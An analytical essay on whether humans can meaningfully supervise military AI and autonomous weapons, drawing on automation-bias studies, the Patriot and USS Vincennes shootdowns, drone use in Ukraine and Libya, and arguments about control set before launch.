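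In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were also aged 25 or under and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those where its advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

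The difference is large, but its cause is unclear. The cadets had more background in AI and got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, but neither factor predicted the errors once the researchers included both in their model. Military training may explain the difference, as may whatever else sets apart people who get into West Point. The cadets also took the test three years later than the civilians, and for course credit.

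The rates probably understate the problem because they seem to include people who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The comparison is meant to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But if 702 people each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45% of them, there would be about 1,580 trials with advice in total, whether or not the participant agreed with it, and the study's count is 1,592. The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, so that finding may not be strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

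The cadets will become officers, but they were not trained operators of any system like this one. Evidence about experts comes mostly from civilian work. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did realistic versions of their own work. This is encouraging for armed forces, since a trained operator has knowledge and a reason to care.

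The aircraft experiments were easier than real oversight in two ways. Participants formed their own opinion before they received the machine's advice, whereas an operator at a console usually sees the machine's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. If a machine is wrong once in 20 or once in 200 cases, the operator has to stay alert through a long run of correct answers, which is the condition Bainbridge worried about. None of these experiments tested trained weapon operators on their own equipment with errors that rare.

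### A Patriot crew that trusted a wrong classification

Late on 22 March 2003, two days into the Iraq war, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, the computer of a US Army Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

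The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many contributing causes that the British board of inquiry found. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile could have been limited to the known threat from Iraq, but they covered the many types in use around the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries but hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

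The crew also had little independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The board thought such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

The Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Yet waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. The crew complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence, which the board also criticised as not robust enough.

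A Patriot battery also shot down an American F/A-18 during the same war, killing its pilot. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* attributes both incidents to automation bias, and reports that operators accepted the computer's classification despite having seen that some displays were incorrect. The British summary mentions no such warning signs in the Tornado case, where the crew seems to have trusted the system mainly because their organisation had taught them to, rather than through individual lapses. Bode and Huelss similarly argue that the operators were clearly in the loop but lacked the information to question the system competently.

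After the shootdowns, the US Army tried to make Patriot operators more vigilant. Hawley (2017), who led that effort, had by then spent more than 35 years studying how people work with air and missile defence systems. But vigilance alone wouldn't have enabled the crew that shot down the Tornado to identify it. An alert crew with the same screen, the same instructions and no signal from the aircraft might well have fired too.

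### USS Vincennes and the airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that all 290 people on board died.

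The Vincennes's Aegis combat system, which tracks many aircraft at once, recorded what its sensors detected, so investigators could compare the crew's memories with the data. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) gives the sequence of events almost second by second.

Early in the flight, a sailor queried the aircraft and read a military code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment kept receiving signals from the area where he had first pointed it after the airliner had moved on. He announced a possible F-14. The ship's main system showed only a code of the kind airliners send, although a military aircraft could send one too. One officer told the captain that it might be a commercial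 aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this and continued directing the fight with the gunboats.

As the airliner came within about 15 nautical miles, a petty officer began to report that it was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. He repeated the report whenever the line was free, and by the end he was shouting. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have seen the true altitude on his own console, but he passed on the false report without checking. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" people he knew to be reliable. When the ship fired, the aircraft was at nearly 13,000 feet and climbing, but the crew afterwards reported that it had been at 7,800 feet and descending.

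A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain how trained people could misread a number in this way. Once people are convinced that they are under attack, they may reject facts that don't fit that belief and perceive ones that do. The crew had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack that weekend and were already in combat.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The captain had been told that an F-14 was approaching and ignoring repeated warnings, and he had less than five minutes to decide. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, defended the captain but wrote that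 the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data. All three officers were assessing their own service or command, and they did not have Iran's evidence, including the flight recorder.

The crew misread accurate data from which they could have worked out a better answer, rather than overruling a machine that had the right one. Kahn and colleagues, in their West Point study, use the case as an example of algorithm aversion and write that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The inquiry doesn't support this. According to Crowe, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and he regarded that as a matter for human judgment.

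In their earlier study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's organisational bias towards the Patriot system with the Navy's bias towards the people who operate Aegis. Either bias can lead to disaster. A rule to trust the computer would have helped on the Vincennes only if the computer could have provided the information the crew needed. The same rule contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

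### Review times for AI-generated targets in Gaza

In the war in Gaza, Israel has used software called Gospel and Lavender to help choose targets. Both are decision aids rather than autonomous weapons. They recommend targets, people decide whether to act on the recommendations, and a separate weapon carries out the strike. They matter here because only the person's review can stop a wrong recommendation from leading to an attack.

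Nobody seriously disputes that the Israeli military has used such tools, but how carefully people reviewed the output is contested. In April 2024 the magazine +972, with its Hebrew partner Local Call, published accounts by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

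Kahn and colleagues side partly with the military. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they think the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If commanders decide that a certain level of confidence is enough, reviewers may have little to do beyond a quick check, and some reviews could be short while others are thorough. The testimony comes from people outsiders can't identify and the denial from the organisation they accuse, so records of how long reviewers spent, what they looked at and how many recommendations they refused would be much better evidence than either.

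How often reviewers reject the software's output would probably be more informative than how many seconds they spend on each review. A reviewer might take 20 seconds to confirm something that colleagues had already spent days establishing, or spend an hour rereading the intelligence that misled the software. If commanders did instruct people to accept the output above some threshold, automation bias is the wrong diagnosis. Kahn and colleagues argue that, in military procedures generally, when orders require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior levels of the organisation.

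### How many errors must a reviewer catch?

Suppose that a machine nominates 1,000 targets and is wrong about 5% of them, and that a reviewer catches 30% of the errors. (These figures are illustrative.) The reviewer stops 15 of the 50 wrong nominations and lets 35 through, so 3.5% of all nominations are uncaught errors.

If a commander wants an error rate of no more than 1%, only 10 of the 50 errors may get through, so the reviewer must catch at least 40, or 80%. In general, the reviewer must catch at least 1 − (permitted error rate ÷ machine's error rate) of the errors, which here is 1 − 1/5. This standard is demanding because the 50 bad nominations are scattered among 950 good ones.

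A catch rate means little unless we also know how many valid targets the reviewer refuses. A reviewer who refused 30% of nominations at random would catch about 30% of the errors, but would also refuse 285 valid targets. An armed force that claims effective oversight should therefore be able to give both numbers.

Suppose that engineers improve the machine until it is wrong only 2% of the time. The reviewer then needs to catch only half of the errors to reach 1%. But if Lyell and Coiera are right that people check accurate machines less, the catch rate may fall, say to 10%. Then 1.8% of nominations are uncaught errors. This is still better than 3.5%, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the machine. The reviewer now changes the outcome in only 2 cases out of 1,000.

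The West Point figures can't be used to estimate the catch rate. Some cadets had probably already given the same wrong answer as the machine and kept it, so the figures don't show that cadets resist more than 90% of bad advice. The cadets also received bad advice far more often than an operator would.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence for training is the most promising, although it is indirect. The cadets made fewer than half as many errors as the civilians, but people are not assigned to West Point at random, so something other than training may explain the difference. The content of training clearly matters too. The inquiry described the Patriot crew as fully trained, but their training had taught them to trust the system. The Tornado case suggests training people to recognize false alarms. Armed forces could insert known errors into exercises without warning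 and count how many the reviewers catch, which would also supply the missing number in the calculation above.

Better displays would prevent some mistakes. The large screens on the Vincennes could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to look down at a separate console. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. This is sensible, but it may not prevent every such error, since one man reported the opposite of what his console correctly showed.

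On-screen warnings look weaker. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts that would keep drivers attentive. Drivers could easily ignore them, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, and four months later the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the update. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that designs work best when they make users engage critically with the output and verify it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For a targeting system, this might mean asking the operator to classify the object before the machine's label appears. The aircraft experiments used that order but didn't compare it with the reverse, so they don't show how much it helps.

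A weapon that shows how sure it is can help an operator judge its choices, but only if the stated confidence is accurate. The West Point study offers a limited test of how people use such information, because the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration. But the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the labels carried no information about accuracy. The result shows that trained people will use a statement of confidence, but a weapon may report high confidence and be wrong on a battlefield unlike the one in its tests.

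If two reviewers each catch 30% of the errors and work independently, together they catch 51%, because both miss only 49% (70% of 70%). Reaching the 80% target would take five such reviewers. But reviewers who share a screen, a briefing and a commander are not independent. On the Vincennes, three others supported the petty officer's belief that the airliner was descending. Their support added evidence only if they had reached that conclusion separately, and Crowe noted that it wasn't clear whether they had.

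The nearby frigate USS Sides offered something closer to an independent check. It tracked the same aircraft with its own radar and showed it climbing. Its captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. One of his crew thought it was a pilgrim flight and recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who didn't remember hearing this. The Sides had the better picture, but it was under the tactical control of the Vincennes, which was about to fire. A second reviewer needs separate information, a direct line to the person who decides, and the authority to make that person wait.

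## Can supervision keep up with speed, numbers and jamming?

Even a well-trained operator who has good information and makes no mistakes may be too late or too busy to intervene, or may be out of contact. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a person on the loop needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and some means of doing so, such as a radio link.

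### Half a minute for one missile

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 10 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second. (The figures are illustrative.) The missile will reach the ship in about 33 seconds, but the crew must decide sooner. If the ship's interceptor has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres out, it must do so within about 27 seconds of detection. An interceptor flying at 600 metres per second takes just over 3 seconds to cover that distance, so the crew must fire within about 23 seconds of detection.

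The operator may need 4 seconds to notice the track, 10 to assess whether it is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and 4 to decide. If the command takes another second to reach the launcher, the total is 19 seconds. That leaves about 4 seconds, which one radio call to headquarters would use up.

The time available is the distance between detection and interception, divided by the closing speed, minus the interceptor's flight time. With these figures, a person can approve each shot as long as the missile is slower than about 360 metres per second, slightly faster than sound. At 600 metres per second the crew has only 10 seconds, and the radar would have to detect the missile more than 15 kilometres away to allow the same 19-second check. Better sensors can sometimes provide this extra distance, but they help less against a missile that skims the sea, because it stays below the horizon until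 late.

If time runs out before the operator decides, a weapon that needs approval to fire (operator in the loop) holds its fire and the missile may hit the ship, while one that fires unless stopped (operator on the loop) may shoot down a friendly aircraft. A navy that expects fast missiles therefore has a strong reason to use the automatic mode, but this shifts some of the danger from its sailors to anyone else flying nearby. The weapon can't distinguish airliners from missiles by speed alone, because an airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, close to the speed of some anti-ship missiles.

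Having enough time doesn't guarantee a real check, as the Patriot and Vincennes cases show. A time budget can therefore show that a live check is impossible, but not that one will work.

Armed forces have so far accepted very short checks mainly where little else could go wrong. The ICRC cites a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 49 weapons that met its definition of autonomous. In 2019 people supervised almost all such weapons in real time. Most protected ships, bases or territory from incoming projectiles, and crews mostly switched on the autonomous modes for limited periods, in places where civilians faced less risk. If a commander already knows no friendly or civilian aircraft are in the area, the 10-second assessment in the example might shrink to 2 or 3 seconds, but such a short check would be much harder to defend near a busy airport.

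### How many weapons can one person supervise?

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of machines one person can run the fan-out. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it. While one machine works alone, the operator can attend to others, so:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

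Suppose a loitering munition searches for 100 seconds on average before it finds a possible target, and the operator takes 20 seconds to check it. During those 100 seconds the operator can check targets for five other munitions, so the fan-out is 6. But a proper legal check may take 60 seconds, because the operator has to look at who is nearby and find out whether any friendly units are in the area. The fan-out is then about 2.7, so one person can supervise only two munitions.

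For one operator to run 20 of these munitions, an armed force would have to either cut each check to about 5 seconds or keep the 60-second check and let each munition work for 19 minutes between checks. The second option probably means letting the munition make more of the decisions, which an outnumbered army would be tempted to do. Ukraine sees autonomy partly as a way to reduce the decisions each operator has to make, and potentially to let one person run many systems, according to the Ukrainian news report *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, from UNIAN.

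Even a fan-out of 6 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the munitions need attention at perfectly regular intervals. With six munitions and 20-second checks, the operator is busy throughout every two-minute cycle, so two simultaneous requests are enough to start a queue. In a standard queueing model where search and check times vary randomly around their averages (with exponential distributions), a request waits about 28 seconds on average before the operator looks at it. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 300 metres in that time. With six munitions and 60-second checks, the average wait is more than three minutes.

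Requests in battle are likely to bunch together more than the model assumes, since a single convoy may trigger several munitions at once. If three munitions report together and each check takes a minute, the third waits two minutes for its check to begin. It must either hold its attack and perhaps lose the target, or attack without a check. An operator who sees the queue growing also has a reason to check less carefully.

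The US military research agency DARPA tested the control of large swarms in its OFFSET programme, which held field exercises roughly every six months. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a system that its developers tested at five urban training ranges over four years. They aimed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles. They report that by the later exercises they had enough experience to field large swarms consistently by giving them objectives for the whole mission.

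In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) estimated the workload of another team's operator during the final OFFSET exercise. Their estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the operator still completed the missions. The researchers concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of that size.

This is good evidence that one person can get a swarm to do a job, but not that the same person could judge 100 separate attacks. Completing a mission while overloaded is worrying for supervision, because an operator can skip target checks and still complete the mission. The mission's success would not show how many checks they had skipped.

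### Why jamming favours drones that finish an attack alone

A radio-controlled drone is especially likely to lose its link just before impact. By then it is far from its operator, perhaps behind hills or buildings, and close to any jammer that protects the target. Its own movements can also break the link. According to UNIAN, the Hornet, a strike drone used by Ukraine, communicates through a Starlink terminal whose antenna can lose the satellite in a steep dive.

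Ukrainian operators use "target lock", which lets the software finish the approach to a marked target even if the video or command link fails. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert, writes in *Lethal algorithms* that one such package guides a drone through the last 500 metres. If a drone flew at 25 metres per second, this would take 20 seconds. If the command link failed at the start, the operator couldn't call off the attack even if a bus pulled up beside the target.

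How much autonomy a drone needs under jamming depends on where it loses its link to the operator. If the link lasts until the target is in view, target lock is enough. If the link fails 30 kilometres earlier, the operator can't mark the target. The drone can still fly to stored coordinates, perhaps by comparing the ground below with satellite images, but this only works for stationary targets. To hit a moving truck, the drone has to find and select it without the operator.

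*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, argues that without a satellite network like Starlink or a complex chain of relays, Russia's long-range weapons can attack only objects in the rear whose coordinates it already knows. Weapons that search for targets on their own would let Russia attack moving targets there too. The investigation adds that large numbers of cheap weapons would make up for recognition software that was wrong 25% of the time. That may be true for the attacker, but sending more drones doesn't protect the people they hit by mistake.

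Forces can respond to jamming without letting the machine select targets. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Operators can also give up an attack when they lose contact, but that is a military disadvantage, and a force that loses many drones this way will want an alternative.

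### What is known about Ukraine and Russia

By late 2026 there was good evidence that both sides used drones that could finish an attack on a target a person had chosen. The evidence that machines chose their own targets was weaker, but had become hard to dismiss.

*Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian technology magazine, reports that in June 2026 drone pilots in Ukraine still flew manually towards the target, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the flight. McAuliffe gives an example from November 2025, when a Ukrainian drone lost its link but still hit the Russian tank that a person had selected. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports that, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, both sides have put automated guidance for the final approach into service.

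Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases with drones smuggled in on trucks, is harder to classify. According to the Ukrainian account that UNIAN relays, some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and the route, but it isn't clear from this account whether they had also chosen each aircraft.

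The Russian V2U drone is a stronger candidate for a weapon that selects its own targets. According to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026), Beskrestnov examined several captured examples and said in September 2025 that earlier ones had a mobile-phone modem, but that he had now seen three without any communications link. A drone without a link has no control signal to jam. He also said that the drone could patrol a road or railway in search of targets, and that there had been attacks on crowds at a market.

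The missing modem shows that nobody could have stopped those drones after launch, but they may have been flying to coordinates that people had entered before launch rather than choosing their own targets. To find out which, investigators need to know what the software was programmed to find.

Ukrainian investigators say they have that kind of evidence from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that the drones in that series of attacks had no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. An unencrypted on-board computer held images of the terrain and code that, according to the investigators, showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

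This is much more informative than a missing antenna, but it comes from one side in the war. The New York Times photographed the computers from two of the drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds, from the same investigation, that this drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached its intended target. If so, neither the operators nor the software chose the place where it exploded.

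In August 2026 Russia's deputy defence minister, Yevkurov, said that Russia was paying special attention to modules with elements of AI that could find and strike targets by themselves, according to *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026), from the state news agency Sputnik. He was speaking about new equipment during a visit to a training ground. His statement is evidence of what Russia wants, but it doesn't establish what any drone has done in combat.

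Ukraine has made similar claims about its own weapons. According to McAuliffe, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine had used a drone in Crimea that could select targets without contact with a pilot, but wasn't mass-producing it. Meduza describes these attacks as tests and notes that nobody has reported deaths from them. McAuliffe also mentions reports of autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, but those may have been programmed in advance.

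There are no reliable figures for how common machine selection is. McAuliffe says that drones with any kind of AI guidance are reportedly a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, so those that select targets must be rarer still. Beskrestnov said both sides were in the early stages of testing machine selection in combat. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at the talks in Geneva in November 2026 said drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but not widely.

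Having "a human in the loop" doesn't necessarily mean that a human chooses the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former Ukrainian drone operator who now works as an analyst, told Business Insider that all the systems on the battlefield largely have a human in the loop. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* likewise says that operators will remain necessary, but he describes an operator who guides a drone to an area, where it searches for the target and identifies it on its own. In that case, the drone may well be choosing the target.

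### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Long before these reports from Ukraine, many journalists thought an autonomous weapon might have killed people in Libya. In 2020 Turkey was helping the government in Tripoli fight Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and attacked Haftar's convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition.

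The Panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which it called "fire, forget and find". It also wrote that the drones and the autonomous weapons continually harassed retreating units, so it was claiming that one side had used such weapons in combat.

But the passage doesn't describe a specific attack, with a date, place or victim, in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. Because of the word "or", it's unclear which weapons hit the convoys, and the sentence about programming describes only what the munitions could do. Their operators may have watched the video and picked each target. The passage therefore doesn't support the claim that an autonomous weapon killed someone in Libya, although it doesn't rule it out.

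The Panel was mainly trying to establish who had broken the arms embargo. Its table of violations lists Turkey as responsible for the transfer of the Kargu-2, which the Panel identified on 27 May 2020. It also lists a radar-hunting Harpy, but both entries record transfers, not attacks. Photographs or wreckage can help prove that a weapon reached a country, but they rarely show which mode its crew used.

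The Panel wrote that a Turkish electronic warfare system had neutralised Haftar's drones. A force that had just jammed its enemy's drones would have had good reason to value a munition that could work without a link to its operator.

### Supervising the group instead of each attack

One response to all three limits is to supervise at a higher level. The operator gives a group of 50 munitions an area and a task, watches the group's overall progress instead of checking each munition, and stops or redirects the group if something looks wrong. One decision then covers many weapons, so the fan-out calculation for individual checks no longer applies. The operator can also set the area and task before the missiles arrive or the link fails.

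*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a version of this for exploration. The user marks regions of interest on a tablet, and the robots communicate to divide up the search. The user doesn't have to manage each robot or watch the swarm constantly. The researchers tried the method in an OFFSET field exercise, but had not yet tested how much mental effort it would save a user who was also doing another task.

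Commanders have always worked this way to some extent. An artillery commander, for example, doesn't approve every shell. Supervising munitions as a group can also catch errors that are hard to see from a single attack. If scouts reported six tanks in a valley and the munitions have already made 15 attacks, something has probably gone wrong, and the operator should stop the rest.

The comparison with a general is partly misleading, because a general's soldiers can see that a truck is full of children, hold their fire and report it. A commander supervising a group of autonomous weapons may have nobody below them who understands what is happening around each target. The weapons may also react to one another in ways nobody planned, so the commander can't assume that the group will behave as each weapon would on its own.

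The operator loses the details that the law of war often depends on. A map may show that the group is in the right area and has attacked 12 vehicles, but not that a crew was surrendering or that an ambulance had stopped beside the ninth vehicle, unless someone or something is looking for these things. Even if the operator knows from trials that 2% of attacks are wrong (an illustrative figure), they can only expect about 4 wrong engagements in 200 attacks. They don't know which 4, so they can't prevent them without stopping the whole group.

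Engineers could design the weapons to refer doubtful cases to a person. Suppose 50 munitions each find a target within ten minutes and refer 10% of these targets to an operator. The operator can manage five checks at a minute each, even if a few have to wait. But the other 45 attacks go ahead without a check, and the software decides which cases count as doubtful. It may refer a half-hidden tank that a person would approve at once, but not a bus that it has classified with high confidence as a troop carrier.

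## Can limits set before launch count as control?

When nobody can check each attack in time, people can still decide beforehand where, when and what a weapon may attack. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that such limits can be enough for meaningful human control, even over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch.

### Wood's argument

Wood starts from the claim that machines don't decide anything. A weapon takes in sensor readings and runs a process that people designed, so the decision to use force stays with whoever released the weapon. Tim McFarland made much the same point in a 2018 ICRC blog post, *Autonomous control is human control*. McFarland says a commander chooses between a human decision made live and a human decision process that somebody defined earlier and wrote into software.

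People can then limit what that process may lead to. Some limits come from the hardware. A drone with a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The user also chooses where and during which hours the weapon operates, and can tighten the target profile by requiring matching readings from several sensors before an attack, or by loading a list of markings that identify objects the weapon must not strike.

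Wood illustrates this with an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible user would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or release it at night, when enemy tanks are still deployed but farmers are probably at home.

Wood says that if a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and releases a weapon that can do this, each vehicle it hits is a result of the soldier's will. If it hits a bulldozer, and the soldier knew this could happen, Wood holds that the soldier is still in control and responsible. He compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that there may be civilians inside. He argues that people never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion.

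Wood adapts his example of a thermostat that leaves his office too cold for a sick colleague to make it closer to an autonomous weapon. The new thermostat measures how warm Wood himself feels, gets better at this through machine learning, and adjusts the heating in ways he can't easily follow. He can change its settings only early in the morning. On the day his colleague visits, Wood is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Wood again concludes that he is in control and should have thought of his colleague that morning.

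But the colleague might decide at noon to drop by. Wood would have forgotten nothing, yet he couldn't use the thermostat to protect his colleague. His argument therefore shows that people can control a tool and be responsible for choosing it, but not that they can prevent a particular harm once the tool is running.

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if its user has decided what should happen and understands the system well enough to bring that about. With a "will-offloading" system, the user hands over the choice. His main example of will-offloading is software that recommends targets, since automation bias may lead people to defer to it. On this view, an officer who approves each strike on a program's advice may have less control than one who releases a weapon that nobody can recall.

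But the distinction is about how people use a machine, and Wood accepts that good design and training can keep target-recommending software from having this effect. By the same logic, people can hand over their will to a weapon. A commander might ask a planning program to propose the search area, hours and sensor settings, then accept them with one click. The weapon would then operate within limits that nobody had really chosen. Wood expects users to think through the whole context before launch, but nothing about the weapon makes them do so.

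### A ban in disguise?

Wood also argues that some definitions of meaningful human control, from groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, are "bans in disguise". If control requires a person to direct or supervise each attack, a weapon that works without supervision can never qualify, however tightly people limit it. He adds that the same standard would rule out weapons most people accept, including systems that shoot down missiles, and perhaps munitions that split into several warheads in flight.

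The charge is right about the logic, but there was little disguise, since Human Rights Watch openly argued that only a ban could guarantee such control. A standard isn't mistaken just because some weapons can never meet it. The point about accepted weapons is harder for Wood's opponents to answer, but they can make an exception for missile defence, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do.

Wood also criticises a paper by Roff and Moyes, but Roff had already rejected the idea that control must be physical. In a 2024 post for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she described human control as the whole set of structures that people create to manage the conduct of war, which is fairly close to Wood's view. They still seem to disagree about whether one set of limits can authorise a series of attacks, since Roff and Moyes wanted a new human judgement for each attack.

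### Control before the pilot takes off

In many ordinary airstrikes, people make the important decisions long before anyone releases a weapon. Merel Ekelhof describes one such mission in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post from a project in which she spoke with more than 50 practitioners. An F-16 pilot flies through cloud and heavy rain at night to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target, and planners have estimated the risk to civilians and recommended the weapons.

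The pilot flies to the release area, where a computer suggests when to drop the bombs. The pilot never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment. Control is spread over many people at different stages, so Ekelhof would ask whether the military organisation as a whole has meaningful control. She thinks it may be wrong to ask this about the pilot.

Her account supports Wood because it shows that armed forces already rely on judgements people made earlier and elsewhere. But in her example, somebody did judge the particular compound. When a weapon searches for anything that fits a profile, everyone in the organisation may do their job well without anyone having considered the particular object it attacks.

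In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes replacing live control with two certifications. Military decision-makers would certify that a target is legitimate, and under what conditions. Manufacturers and the armed forces that buy the weapon would certify that it can identify such a target, and respond to changes around it, better than people would in similar circumstances.

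She doubts that live control is worth much under pressure. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors that helped cause the accident.

According to Cummings, the Tomahawk cruise missile passes her test against buildings and bridges, which don't move and which planners can map. But only a small percentage of targets are like this. She considered the image recognition of 2019 far too unreliable for targets that move or appear unexpectedly. Drones have since used on-board recognition in combat, but that doesn't prove they identify targets better than people, which her test requires.

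People can also certify the wrong target. In 1999 the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with the same type of bomb as in Ekelhof's example, and killed three journalists. The planners meant to destroy a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but they had the wrong coordinates and their review didn't catch the mistake. Because the strike hit the location they had chosen, tighter limits on the weapon would not have saved the embassy, but someone who recognised the building before release might have.

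### Can human control make compliance worse?

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that human control over future weapons that keep learning while they operate may sometimes make it harder to comply with the law. The law requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and Hua thinks a person should be able to intervene only if this helps to spare them.

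In Hua's example, a weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor overrides it and picks target Y, which seems more obviously lawful. The article says Y would kill fewer people, but this is apparently a mistake, because the argument only works if Y would kill more than ten. Hua concludes that if Y is worse, the duty of constant care would require the armed force to shield the weapon from its supervisor.

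Hua adapts a standard from the legal scholar Alan Schuller, under which no one needs to intervene if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law. Hua adds that the weapon should comply as well as is feasible. This standard doesn't require anyone to predict each of the weapon's actions. Similarly, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing its moves in advance.

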